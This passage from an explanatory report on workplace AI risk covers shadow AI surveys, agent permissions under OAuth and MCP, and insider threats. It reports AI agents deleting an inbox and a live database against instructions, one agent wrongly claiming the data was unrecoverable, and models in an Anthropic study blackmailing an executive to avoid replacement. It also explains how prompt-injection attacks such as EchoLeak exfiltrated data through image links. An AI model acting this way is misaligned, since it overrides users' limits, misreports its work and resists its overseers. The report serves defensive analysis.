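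It is debatable how reassuring this is. The study relies on what senior people knew and chose to tell, and several admitted that their monitoring worked only in part. Twenty-seven organisations are also too few to rule out rare harms. The researchers worry that the absence of visible harm is itself a problem, because leaders cite it as a reason to tolerate small breaches until these become routine. That is plausible, but it is a prediction. More than three years after ChatGPT appeared, these leaders knew of widespread use and could point to no serious damage, which is some evidence against the "simmering threat" in the study's subtitle.

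### What browser records show

Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) uses telemetry (usage data that software collects automatically) from LayerX, a browser-security firm that Akamai had recently bought. LayerX's *State of AI Usage Report 2026* (2026) contains the same figures, so the two reports are one set of evidence. About 18% of employees used AI in a week, 30% in a month, 41% in a quarter and 48% over a longer period.

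A small group of users had a large share of the conversations. The median user had 12 conversations, the average was 36, and the top 5% had at least 144 each, so the top 5% had at least a fifth of all conversations and the less active half had at most a sixth. These figures must cover only people who use AI, because LayerX recorded no AI use by about half of employees, and the median for the whole workforce would then be zero. The top 5% of users are therefore only about 2.4% of staff.

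Akamai and LayerX conclude that risk is concentrated in the few heaviest users, and advise security teams to watch them most closely. The data only partly support this. LayerX detected sensitive data in 6.5% of conversations, but neither company breaks that figure down by type of user. Heavy users surely account for many of those conversations, but a single upload by a casual user can matter more than a year of someone else's email drafts, and the Samsung engineers' three leaks did not require heavy use.

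LayerX also found that about 47% of conversations ran through personal identities. Of the rest, 14% ran through a work email address attached to a personal licence, so about 55% of all conversations took place outside an enterprise licence. Personal identities accounted for over 60% of ChatGPT conversations, but about 9% of those in the version of Copilot that Microsoft sells with its office software. Akamai goes too far when it says that the providers were training on the data in those work-email accounts, since users of personal plans can opt out.

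Akamai does not say how many companies or people the data cover, or over what period. The companies are also customers that chose to buy browser monitoring, and they may have had a particular reason to.

### Why surveys and telemetry give different rates

The figures below all pass for "the rate of shadow AI" in presentations and news stories. Each one measures something different.

| Source | People or activity counted | What counts as a yes | Rate |
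|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | Employees who use AI, 47 countries | Ever used AI in a way that broke policy | 44% |
| BlackFog | Employees at larger UK and US firms | Uses tools the employer has not sanctioned | 49% |
| Okta | Employees | Uses AI tools without approval | 52% |
| PagerDuty | Office staff at large firms who have used AI for work | Ever used a tool they believed policy barred | 66% |
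| LayerX | AI conversations at its customers | Conversation used a personal identity | 47% |

The surveys count people and LayerX counts conversations, so their rates can differ widely and both be correct. If each of ten analysts holds 49 conversations on the company's account and one on a personal account, a survey would find that 100% of the analysts broke the rule, while telemetry would show 2% of conversations on personal accounts. If instead one analyst holds 500 conversations on a personal account and the other nine hold ten each on the company's, the survey rate is 10% and the telemetry rate is 85%. Verizon uses a different measure, the share of users who reach AI services from non-corporate accounts. Cyberhaven (2026), another seller of data-security software, counts movements of data and active users.

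Survey results depend on how the question is worded. An employee at a firm with no AI policy may well say yes to BlackFog's question about unsanctioned tools and no to PagerDuty's about forbidden ones. PagerDuty's respondents also answered from their own understanding of the rules, which may be mistaken. Telemetry can usually identify the account but can't show whether someone gave permission, so CISA's acting director, who had an exception, would look like any other user of public ChatGPT. An employee planning a holiday at lunch on a personal account would add to the 47%, while one who signed up for an unapproved tool with a work address might not.

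In BlackFog's survey, 86% of employees said they used AI for work at least weekly. The Melbourne figure was 31%, and LayerX recorded 18%. Differences in date, country and job explain some of this, since the Melbourne sample includes factory workers and dates from a year earlier. But people are also poor at recalling how often they do small things, and online panels may attract those who are comfortable with new software. Surveys probably understate rule-breaking, because some respondents will not admit to it.

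The widest gap is in how many people link AI tools to other company systems. In BlackFog's survey, 51% of respondents said they had connected AI tools to work systems or apps without IT approval. LayerX found that 0.16% of users had used a connector, the feature that links an assistant such as ChatGPT to a mailbox or shared drive. Sampling differences could not plausibly account for a ratio of about 300 to one. Some respondents may have counted a browser add-on, or even pasting text between programs, as integration, while LayerX counted only connectors.

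LayerX monitors the browser, so it can miss a chatbot on a personal phone or home computer. Half of PagerDuty's respondents had used a personal device to complete work with AI. The Australian interviewees worried about the same thing, noting that anyone can photograph a screen. Telemetry from company devices is therefore likely to miss much of the use that employees try hardest to hide, and those employees may not admit to it in a survey either.

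## How AI agents act with an employee's permissions

Few employees may have linked an AI tool to company systems so far, if LayerX's browser records are more accurate than BlackFog's survey answers. Linking one changes the kind of risk, because an analyst who pastes text into a chatbot chooses that text, while a chatbot connected to the analyst's mailbox selects what to open and may also be able to send, edit and delete messages.

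### From the sign-in to the action

An agent can't read a mailbox until somebody gives it access. With OAuth, the agent's program sends the employee's browser to the company's mail service, where the employee signs in as usual. The mail service then shows a consent screen listing the permissions the agent wants, which OAuth calls scopes. Reading and sending mail may be separate scopes. When the employee clicks "allow", the mail service returns a one-time code, which the program exchanges for an access token.

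The program never receives the password because the mail service accepts the token instead. Access tokens usually expire within hours, but many services also issue a longer-lived token that the program can use to get new ones. An analyst who connects an agent for one quarterly report may therefore leave it with access for months. Most of these tokens are bearer tokens, which the service accepts from anyone who presents them, including a thief.

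Developers often skip the consent screen and instead copy a key, in effect a long password for software, from a service's settings page and give it to the agent. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, shows how to include such a key in the command that starts a connected program. An agent on the employee's laptop may not need to be given access for some tasks, because the files are already there and the browser may already be signed in.

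After that, the agent works in a loop. For the quarterly report, it would go roughly like this:

1. The agent's program sends the language model the analyst's instruction and a list of tools, such as "search mail", "read message" and "send message", each with a short description.
2. The model returns either an answer for the analyst or a tool call, which is a piece of text naming a tool and its inputs, such as a mail search for the customer's name.
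3. The program carries out the call and attaches the analyst's token. The mail service checks that the token is valid and covers the request, then returns the results.
4. The program adds the results to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which produces the next call or the finished report.

When an analyst asks an AI agent to send an email, the model only produces text. The program around it holds the analyst's access token and turns the text into actions. The mail service receives neither the analyst's instruction nor the model's reasoning, so it can check whether the analyst may send mail but not whether the analyst wanted to send this message to this address.

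Some products pause before step 3 and ask the employee to approve the call. The mail service doesn't require this approval, so it will accept the same request if the employee turns the pause off or the product never had one.

### The Model Context Protocol

Every online service accepts requests in its own format, so developers of AI tools used to write a separate connection for each one. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, gives them a common format. Anthropic's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes an MCP server as a program that gives the AI application access to a service or a set of files through tools, which are actions such as searching or creating a document. The server can also offer data to read and ready-made prompts. The part of the AI application that talks to the server is called the client. Employees who add a server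 to Claude see it as a connector, the type of feature that LayerX counted.

A tool call under MCP is a short message that contains the tool's name, its inputs, and the name and version of the client software. The client sends it to the server, the server does the work, and the result goes back to the model.

The protocol spread quickly. Its maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of their main developer kits in their July 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Downloads are a poor measure of use because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly. The announcement also includes a more useful figure from Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring computer systems. Agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries the company receives each month.

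What a server can reach depends largely on where it runs. A remote server runs on the internet, usually at the company whose service it connects to. The employee signs in to each one separately, and according to Anthropic, its permissions mirror the employee's own access to that service. A salesperson who can't open the payroll system can't open it through Claude either, but the server may reach every customer contract the salesperson can open.

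The AI application starts a local server by running a command on the employee's own computer. Operating systems decide what a program may open mainly by checking which user started it, so the server gets the employee's rights to files, folders and often the company network. The employee doesn't have to approve this access on a separate consent screen.

A common example is the filesystem server, which lets Claude read, create, move and search files in folders the employee lists, such as the desktop and the downloads folder. But the installation guide from the Model Context Protocol project warns that the server runs with the user's account permissions and can perform any file operation the user could perform by hand. Only the server's own code enforces the folder limit, and the operating system would let the same program open the rest of the employee's files. The limit therefore holds only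 if the code is not malicious and has no serious bugs.

Employees also have to trust whoever wrote that code. The command in the guide downloads the server from a public library and confirms the installation automatically. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) gives the example of a start-up command that installs a package and, in the same line, uploads the private key the user needs to log in to other machines. It requires any application with one-click installation to show the full command and get the user's approval, and it recommends running servers in a restricted environment. An employee who doesn't read command lines will probably click "approve" anyway.

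The protocol leaves much of the security to whoever builds on it. According to the US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), authorisation under MCP is optional and many servers require no authentication. The agency also warns that a server can gain new abilities after the employee has approved it, often without asking for consent again. The protocol's July 2026 release tightened the rules for sign-in, for example by barring a client from reusing one sign-in service's credentials at another, but it did not change the rights that a local server gets from its user.

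### Old permissions become searchable

Employees accumulate access rights over the years. They change teams and keep access to the old team's folders, or a colleague shares a spreadsheet with the whole company because that is quicker than entering individual names. This usually causes no harm because nobody goes looking for the files. An assistant removes that accidental protection when it searches everything the employee can open.

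Suppose a worker has permission to open 40,000 files and opens 300 of them a month. At that rate, opening every file would take at least eleven years. The worker should have lost access to 800 of the files, such as salary sheets from an earlier job in human resources, but mostly opens files for current projects and might never come across any of the 800. The company then connects an assistant that searches all 40,000 files for every question. When the worker asks what the Leeds office costs to run, the best match is an old salary sheet.

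Delegating work to an AI assistant does not change an employee's permissions, so an audit of access rights would find no difference. Harm is more likely, though, and a risk assessment has to account for that. The employee has not broken any rule either. One of the Australian infrastructure managers observed that an AI analysis can reveal what colleagues earn without anyone opening a forbidden file.

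An ordinary search box could have found the same salary sheet, but the worker would have had to think of the right search terms and open the file, at which point most people would realise that they should not be reading it. An assistant can turn a vague question into several searches, read the files it finds and put one figure into a summary. The worker may then paste that summary into a presentation without knowing where the figure came from. The example exaggerates in one respect, since assistants generally search a prepared index and read only the few best matches. The other files stay unread until a question matches them.

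Broad permissions cause the same problem for agents that can write data as well as read it. The NSA describes the MCP server for GitHub, where developers store code. Users gave its tools blanket access to act for them, which could cover both private and public code repositories. A malicious or compromised tool could read from a private repository and publish the contents in a public one without the user knowing. Neither step needed more access than the user had. MCP's developers list wildcard scopes, which cover everything of one type, among common mistakes, and recommend starting with a few permissions and adding others when a task needs them.

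ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* cites a survey by the identity-management vendor SailPoint in which 39% of respondents said agents had accessed unauthorised systems and 33% said agents had accessed inappropriate data. These percentages count respondents who reported a case, so they do not measure how often agents do this. Some cases may not have involved a technical breach, because an agent with an employee's token can normally reach whatever the token allows, whether or not anyone intended it.

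### An agent changes or deletes the wrong thing

An agent with permission to make changes can make the wrong ones. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a safety and alignment director at Meta, described such a case involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. According to NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data*, Yue said the agent deleted her entire inbox even though she had told it to confirm with her before taking any action.

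The likely cause is the way agents handle long sessions. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, known as its context window. When a session fills the window, the agent's program replaces older text with a shorter summary. *Meta Grapples With Rogue AI After Massive Internal Data Leak* reports that technical experts suspected that this process, known as compaction, dropped Yue's instruction. This explanation comes from outside, but it fits the way agents work. An instruction to ask first is only text in the conversation, while the token grants the right to delete mail, so losing the instruction would not remove that right.

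Seven months earlier, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, lost a live database in a similar way. In July 2025 he was building an application with a coding agent from Replit and had told it to make no further changes. The agent deleted the database anyway, including records on about 1,200 executives and as many companies, and then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered. Lemkin restored it with Replit's rollback function. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. Before that change, an agent testing new code could reach the live records. Both accounts started as the users' own public posts, so we can't tell from them how common such losses are.

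Agents can also do harm while completing the task. In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that an AI assistant had booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted that the user had not explicitly approved this and that the agent could not reverse it. Similarly, a workplace agent told to get a supplier meeting this week might cancel somebody else's.

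**Hypothetical example.** An agent takes 200 actions a day for one employee, and each action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, independently of the others. The chance that a single action goes well is 0.999, and the chance that all 200 do is 0.999 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 0.82. The chance of at least one harm in the day is therefore:

1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18%

If an agent has a 0.1% chance of getting each action wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 63% over a working week of 1,000 actions and about 98% over four weeks. The 0.1% is illustrative, not a measured error rate. The calculation is still useful because an agent that is right 99.9% of the time sounds safe enough to leave unsupervised.

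The result depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent, but real errors tend to come in runs. If an agent mistakes one customer's folder for another's, every later action on that folder is also wrong. The risk also varies by action, since searching a mailbox changes nothing while deleting a folder might matter a lot. The table compares three ways of spreading the same average risk over 200 actions.

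| How the risk is spread | Chance of at least one harm in a day | Average harms a day |
|---|---|---|
| Every action has a separate 0.1% chance | 18% | 0.2 |
| 190 actions are harmless and 10 have a separate 2% chance each | 18% | 0.2 |
| Actions come in 20 batches of ten, and each batch has a 0.1% chance of going wrong as a whole | 2% | 0.2 |

If ten of an agent's 200 daily actions carry all the risk, the daily chance of harm hardly changes, but a person could check those ten and ignore the other 190. If errors come in batches, days with harm are nine times rarer, but each one brings ten harms. A manager who judges the agent by a quiet first month could easily be misled.

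Independence is an even worse assumption across a workforce, because employees' agents probably run on the same model with the same settings. If 500 employees each had an agent like this, a faulty update could leave all the agents working normally for months and then make them all fail on one afternoon. The simple formula would instead predict about 90 affected employees every day, which the company would surely notice and fix.

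People make mistakes too, possibly more often than once in a thousand actions. But an employee moving files by hand works slowly enough to notice a mistake after the third file. A fair comparison between employees and AI agents would count harms per finished task and how much of that harm each manages to undo.

### Wrong advice at Meta, March 2026

An agent can also contribute to a data exposure without touching the data. In March 2026 Jyoti Mann of The Information reported such a case at Meta, based on internal communications and an incident report Mann had seen. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum. A software engineer used an in-house agent tool, similar to OpenClaw, to analyse the question, and the agent then posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval.

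An employee followed the advice, which was wrong. For nearly two hours, employees could access systems holding sensitive company and user data they were not authorised to see, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, which summarises the report. Meta classed the incident as Sev 1, its second-highest severity level. The exposure was internal, and Meta found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

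Meta confirmed the incident but disputed how much blame the agent deserved. Its spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, said that "no user data was mishandled" and that the agent had only answered a question. NDTV quotes Clayton as saying the employee knew the answer came from a bot, because a footer identified the post as automated and the employee's own reply showed as much. Clayton said there would have been no incident if the engineer who acted on the advice had "known better, or did other checks". Meta also said that a human could have given the same bad advice.

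The agent used the engineer's access only to post on a forum. A person with their own legitimate access rights then made the change that exposed the data. These events don't support headlines about a rogue agent breaking into data. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, told ITPro that the agent had not needed privileged access and "just needed a human to trust its output". Limiting the agent's access to user data would not have prevented this exposure.

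Meta's reply is less convincing about the step before, when the agent posted the advice. A colleague who gives bad advice has decided to give it, but here the engineer asked for an analysis and the agent, which had permission to post, put it on the forum before the engineer could read it. The engineer might or might not have spotted the mistake, but had no chance to check. The label on the post also helped less than one might hope, since the employee knew that a bot had written the advice and followed it anyway.

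The details come from one leaked incident report and a company with an interest in playing the matter down. The technical advice is not public, so outsiders can't judge whether a competent engineer should have recognised it as wrong. The date is also uncertain, since the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* gives 18 March, while press reports place the exposure in the week before they were published.

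### When the log shows only the employee's name

In each of these cases, an investigator would start with the logs of the affected system. When an agent acts with delegated permissions, those logs may show only the employee's name.

For the worker with 40,000 files, the file server might record that the worker's account opened a dozen old salary sheets in a few seconds. The speed suggests software, but a curious employee with a download script could produce the same entries. To tell the two apart, the investigator needs the question the worker typed. After a deletion like Yue's, the mail log may show that the account holder deleted the messages, while the instruction to ask first is recorded only in the agent's transcript, if there is one.

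Wrong advice is even harder to trace. The log of the system that the Meta employee changed would presumably show a valid command from an authorised person, with no link to the forum post. The post would not necessarily lead back to the engineer's original request. Meta's footer helped, because it at least marked the answer as automated.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) can make records of an agent's activity worse. The NSA found that many implementations keep no logs or record only minimal data about operations, and that linking a session to an identity is left to the developer. Some servers pass on a token they received from the client, which the protocol forbids. According to the protocol's developers, the logs of the service that receives the token may then show the wrong identity as the source of a request. Broad permissions also make the records less useful, because a single token that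 covers everything doesn't show what the employee wanted done. With local servers, Claude Desktop writes the connection logs to a folder on the employee's computer, and the employer may never collect them.

When a company cannot tell an agent's actions from an employee's, both the company and the employee can be harmed. An employee whose agent deleted a shared folder may have to prove that they did not do it themselves, without the transcript if the company has not kept it. An employee who deleted the folder on purpose can also more easily blame the agent.

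### Whether an agent is an insider

Some vendors want to count agents as insiders, and there is a practical reason to do so. Insider-risk teams already know how to list who has access, remove it when someone leaves and look for unusual behaviour, and agents need all of that. In an Okta survey from August 2025, cited by ITPro, 78% of security leaders named the access and permissions of "non-human identities", meaning accounts that belong to software, as their main security concern. Okta sells products that manage such accounts.

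An agent might also act against its employer by its own choice. *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study, tested this by giving 16 models from several developers control of an email account at a made-up company. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive backed down, and Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of trials. In another scenario, models leaked confidential blueprints to a competitor. Direct instructions not to do such things reduced the behaviour but did not end it. However, the researchers had deliberately closed off milder options, and they said they knew of no such case in real use. Claude Opus 4 also blackmailed more often when it wrote that the situation was real (55%) than when it wrote that it was probably being tested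 (6.5%).

Later work suggests that both training and workplace controls can reduce this behaviour. Anthropic reported in 2026 that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, had resorted to blackmail in this evaluation. The result is encouraging, but the scenario was famous by then and newer models may recognise it. Gomez's *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested methods designed for human insiders on ten models in the blackmail scenario. The most effective, a channel for reporting concerns that guaranteed a pause and an independent review, cut the average blackmail rate from about 39% to 1%. This is probably the best evidence for the vendors' view, since a measure meant for aggrieved employees also worked on software.

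Even so, the insider label fits most of the known cases badly. Insider-risk programmes sort people by what they knew and wanted, but an agent that loses an instruction when its program shortens the conversation is neither careless nor disgruntled. Warnings and the threat of dismissal restrain many people but have no obvious equivalent for a program that the company can switch off and restart. Agents also don't show the early signs of a malicious insider, such as debts or a quarrel with a manager. In the Meta case, the agent also lacked the relevant access.

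Calling agents insiders would also make incident statistics less reliable. If an employee's agent emails a contract to the wrong customer, a company could count one negligent employee, one faulty agent or both. Companies that counted differently would report different rates for the same events, and a company that moved such errors into a new "agent" category would appear to have more careful staff than before.

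The strongest argument against calling an AI agent an insider is about responsibility. If an incident report names the agent as the insider, it draws attention away from the decisions to connect the agent and choose its scopes, which are the decisions the company can change. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies do not use the label. They describe agents as systems that inherit the weaknesses of language models, including prompt injection, and that give attackers more places to target.

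The vendors' case is strongest for an agent that runs overnight under its own account with no employee at the keyboard, but a manager still approved that account and decided what it could open. An investigator will probably learn more by starting with that manager than with the agent's motives.

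## Deliberate abuse of AI tools by outsiders and employees

In the leaks and accidents so far, hardly anyone meant harm. The Samsung engineers wanted working code, and the engineer at Meta wanted an answer to a technical question. But an assistant that can search a company's files is also useful to people who do mean harm. An outsider can try to slip instructions to it, and a dishonest employee can ask it for information directly.

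### Prompt injection as a chain of three links

Prompt injection works because a language model receives the employee's request and any emails the agent has fetched as one stretch of text. Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection", explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. The model may therefore follow an instruction in a stranger's email as if the employee had given it.

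According to Willison, an attacker can steal data through an AI model when three conditions hold together: the model receives text from outsiders, can access private data, and can send information out. The agent that prepared the analyst's quarterly report met all three, since it read customers' complaint emails, had access to other customers' contracts in the mailbox, and could send mail.

Taking away any one of these stops the theft, though each has a cost and some other harms remain:

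| Link removed | What the agent may do | Cost to the analyst | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside text | Read the sales database and files written by staff | The report lacks the complaints | Nothing, unless a colleague has saved an outsider's document among the files |
| Private data | Search the public web | The report lacks the order figures | Distort the summary |
| Way out | Read everything and write a plain-text draft | The analyst has to send the report | Distort the draft, or delete files if the agent may edit them |

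Blocking outgoing email is not enough to stop an AI tool from leaking information. Willison notes that a tool can also pass information to an attacker by loading an image from a website or by offering the employee a link to click.

Companies already face this problem with human employees. A fraudster who phones a payroll clerk, posing as the finance director, needs to reach a clerk who has the payroll file and is able to send it. Employers have long tried to keep these three conditions from occurring together, for instance by storing the most sensitive records on computers with no outside connection. The clerk might also find the call odd and ring the director back, and a second clerk might react differently from the first. An assistant may obey without any sign of doubt, and because every employee's copy probably runs on the same model, a trick that works on one may work on the others.

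An attack like this does not fit the usual classes of insider incident, because the attacker never logs in and the employee has not been careless. Credential theft is the closest match, but nobody has stolen a password, so a password reset would not help.

### EchoLeak and later flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams, met all three conditions in early 2025. That January, researchers at the start-up Aim Security found a way to exploit this, which they called EchoLeak, and reported it to Microsoft.

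*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack from Aim's published account. The attacker sent an employee an email that looked like an ordinary business message, and Microsoft's filter for planted instructions let it through. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal files and followed the instructions in it. Its answer included an image whose web address contained confidential details. When the employee's app loaded the image, the request sent those details out of the company, and the employee would have seen at most a broken picture.

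The press called this a "zero-click" attack. The employee did not have to open the email or click anything, but did have to use Copilot. That requirement offers little protection at a company that pays for Copilot, because employees there are likely to use it.

Microsoft took about five months to deal with the flaw, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). It tried a fix in April and found further problems in May. Aim held back its research until June, after the full fix. The Spanish cybersecurity institute's database lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 (INCIBE, *CVE-2025-32711*, 2025).

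Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a real company. Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had not affected customers, and the vulnerability record kept by GCVE (2025) includes a CISA assessment that lists exploitation as "none". The absence of complaints means little, because victims could hardly have reported an attack they couldn't see. Microsoft's statement is better evidence, because Microsoft runs the servers and could search them, although outsiders can't check the result. Reddy and Gujral go too far in presenting EchoLeak as the case that moved prompt injection from theory to practice. EchoLeak was itself a demonstration, and Willison lists similar ones against commercial products going back to April 2023.

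Aim's co-founder, Adir Gruss, blamed the design of AI agents, which handle trusted and untrusted text together. "Imagine a person that does everything he reads," Gruss told Goldman. Willison observes that vendors have mostly fixed such flaws by blocking the route through which data escaped, which leaves the design unchanged.

In June 2026 the data-security company Varonis published SearchLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft had already fixed. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) describes attackers stealing emails and authentication codes through specially made web links, which the victim had to click. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* adds that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 6.5, partly because of the click, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored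 it 7.5 on the assumption that no user action was needed.

The team that found EchoLeak, now at Cato Networks, published three more zero-click attacks on 3 December. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) gives them their collective name. According to Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, all three began with an email the victim never opened, and the data left through an image address in the first, a link inside a document Copilot created in the second, and program code Copilot ran in the third. Cato reported the attacks to Microsoft between late July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed the third flaw on 17 September and the other two in mid-November. Cato knows of no customer who was attacked.

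Copilot had gained some of these abilities since EchoLeak, and each one created another way for data to leak. Cato sells protection for AI tools, so it has an interest in finding the situation alarming, but the three fixes support its complaint that "too little progress has been made".

### How often planted instructions work

A flaw in one product is weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed in general. The largest test comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The researchers built 41 scenarios in which an agent was working on a harmless task, such as sorting email or fixing code, and participants wrote the text it would read next. To succeed, an attack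 had to make the agent take the harmful action and hide it from the user. In one scenario, the agent marked an email about a critical deadline as read and left it out of its summary.

Attempts to fool the models succeeded about 3% of the time overall, ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly harder to fool.

These rates don't translate directly into risk at work. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew which action they had to trigger. Real attackers usually lack this information, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability in a single turn. But a prepared attacker could rehearse on a copy of the same product and send only the attack that worked. Staff from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic also took part in the research, as did government institutes in Britain and the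 United States.

Even a low success rate matters when an attacker can easily make many attempts. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents, makes this argument about repeated use. If an attacker emails 1,000 employees and each email independently has a 0.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 99%. But as with agents' own errors, the emails would probably succeed or fail together, so the attacker would usually fail and occasionally reach a large part of the company.

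Providers have since replaced the models in the competition, and some newer ones do better. Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5, the report released with the model, that it had the best result so far on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark. Comparisons between companies are less certain. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes using Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, on 85 recorded sessions of coding and personal agents. It warns that Gray Swan trained Shade against Claude models, so a different company's model may look safer than it is.

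*INFUSE* (October 2026) tested 19 models over 41,824 runs. A substantial share of its attacks changed what the agent did, and more capable models were not necessarily more robust. Agents seldom refused openly, so an employee would often get no warning that a document contained planted instructions. Stricter written instructions to the agent helped more than any other single defence tested, but their effect on the agent's ordinary work varied between models.

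### Malicious add-ons for personal agents

An attacker doesn't need to send an email if the user installs the harmful instructions. OpenClaw, the open-source agent that deleted Summer Yue's inbox, takes add-ons called skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with program code. Users share them through a public library, ClawHub. Someone who installs a skill may be giving it access to office systems based only on its author's description.

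*ClawdPwned*, an academic study of malicious skills, notes that people connect OpenClaw to Slack workspaces, personal files and financial accounts. A malicious skill could use that access to collect card numbers and passwords, or to post on social media from the owner's accounts.

VirusTotal (2026), Google's service for checking files for malware, separates two kinds of dangerous skill. Many are carelessly made, with passwords written into the code or far more permissions than they need, and VirusTotal links this to people publishing AI-written code without a security check. Others look like useful tools but steal data, install malware or let an outsider control the computer. One user published many of these malicious skills under a single name, which suggests that ClawHub's checks were weak at the time. *OpenClaw's Skill Marketplace and the Emerging AI Supply Chain Threat*, from Unit 42,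 the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes malicious skills that got past automated scanners.

Removing one of the three links gives less protection against a malicious skill that runs its own code, because it can read files and contact a server without the model's help, like any other malicious program. But a skill may also consist largely of plain English, which antivirus software handles badly.

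It is unclear how many of these skills have reached office computers. The Australian infrastructure operators knew of no staff using unapproved agents, but most company records would not show an employee running OpenClaw on a home computer and connecting it to a work mailbox.

### How an assistant can help a dishonest employee

An employee who wants to steal data has to find it, reduce it to something manageable and get it out, and an assistant can help with each step.

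Employees used to need some knowledge of where sensitive files were stored to find them. In *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, John (2026) reports that Copilot shows staff only what they already have permission to see, but that security experts worry about how much that includes. The worker with access to 40,000 files who found an old salary sheet by accident could as easily have asked Copilot for one.

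Summarising helps thieves because copying large amounts of data can expose them. Copying 600 customer files in an evening may set off an alarm, but taking two pages that list the same customers' prices and renewal dates probably won't. A summary also omits the confidentiality labels that many DLP rules look for. Summarising works much better for negotiating positions and price terms, which stay useful when shortened, than for source code and engineering drawings, which lose most of their value. The thief also has to trust that the assistant copied the figures correctly.

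The assistant helps employees less with moving data out of the company, because they could already email files to themselves or photograph the screen. One of the Australian interviewees raised the possibility of pasting text into a personal chatbot account at work and opening it at home.

The greater difficulty for an employer is that an abusive request can look normal. A salesperson who asks an AI assistant to summarize the contract terms of the twenty largest customers may be preparing for a quarterly review or leaving for a competitor. The prompt, the files and the summary would be the same in both cases. Investigators have to look at the circumstances, such as whether those customers were the salesperson's own, whether the salesperson later resigned and where the summary went.

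Secrecy, which also used to be a useful clue, is now a poor one because most of the AI users in the Melbourne survey had hidden their use at least once. A company that treated a hidden chatbot account as a sign of theft would mostly accuse people who were embarrassed about using one.

### Few court cases

Few insiders who used AI appear to have been publicly prosecuted. One prominent case from 2025 and 2026 concerns the destruction of data more than theft. In November 2025 a grand jury indicted Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, twin brothers from Virginia who had worked for a US government contractor. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the brothers set out to harm the company and its government customers after losing their jobs, and that Muneeb deleted about 96 databases in February 2025. The charges also include stealing information.

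The case involves one reported use of AI. *Pair of former U.S. contractors charged with conspiring to delete databases* (regreport.info, 2025) reports that about a minute after Muneeb allegedly deleted a Department of Homeland Security database, he asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs. The brothers' company laptops were blank when they returned them. In May 2026 a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, among other charges, according to CSO Online's *Fired employee sought AI help to hide deletion* (2026). The indictment attributes the AI question to Muneeb, so Sohaib's conviction does not establish whether Muneeb asked it.

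A search engine could have answered the same question. The brothers did the damage with access the company had not fully revoked, and a stricter AI policy would not have prevented that. If anything, the question helps the prosecution, because asking how to clear logs is much stronger evidence of intent than the deletion alone. Employees who consult a chatbot about a crime may leave a clearer record of their plans than earlier insiders did.

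The shortage of cases does not prove that such theft is rare, because employers often settle these matters privately and prosecutors don't need to mention a chatbot when the law punishes the theft either way. Still, the shortage is consistent with the falling share of breaches that come from insider misuse, and for now there is better evidence that dishonest employees could use AI assistants to steal than that they have done so.

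### Workers hired under false names

North Korea's remote workers are far better documented. They apply for remote technology jobs abroad under stolen or invented identities and pass their wages to the government, which needs foreign money because of sanctions. These workers fully meet CISA's definition of an insider, since the employer gives them a login and, often, a laptop.

AI has lowered the skill the scheme requires. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) includes a case study of workers who used Claude to prepare applications, pass technical interviews and then do the job. Anthropic concluded that some could not write basic code or hold a professional conversation in English without Claude. Earlier recruits needed years of training, which limited their number. Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet* (2025), titled after the company's name for the group, likewise describes workers using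 AI since 2024 to expand their operations and steal data.

The best available figure is a count of cases rather than people. Tom's Hardware reported that the security company CrowdStrike had investigated more than 320 incidents of such hiring in the year to June 2025. CrowdStrike could count only the cases it worked on, so the true number is presumably higher, but there is no way to tell from this figure how much higher.

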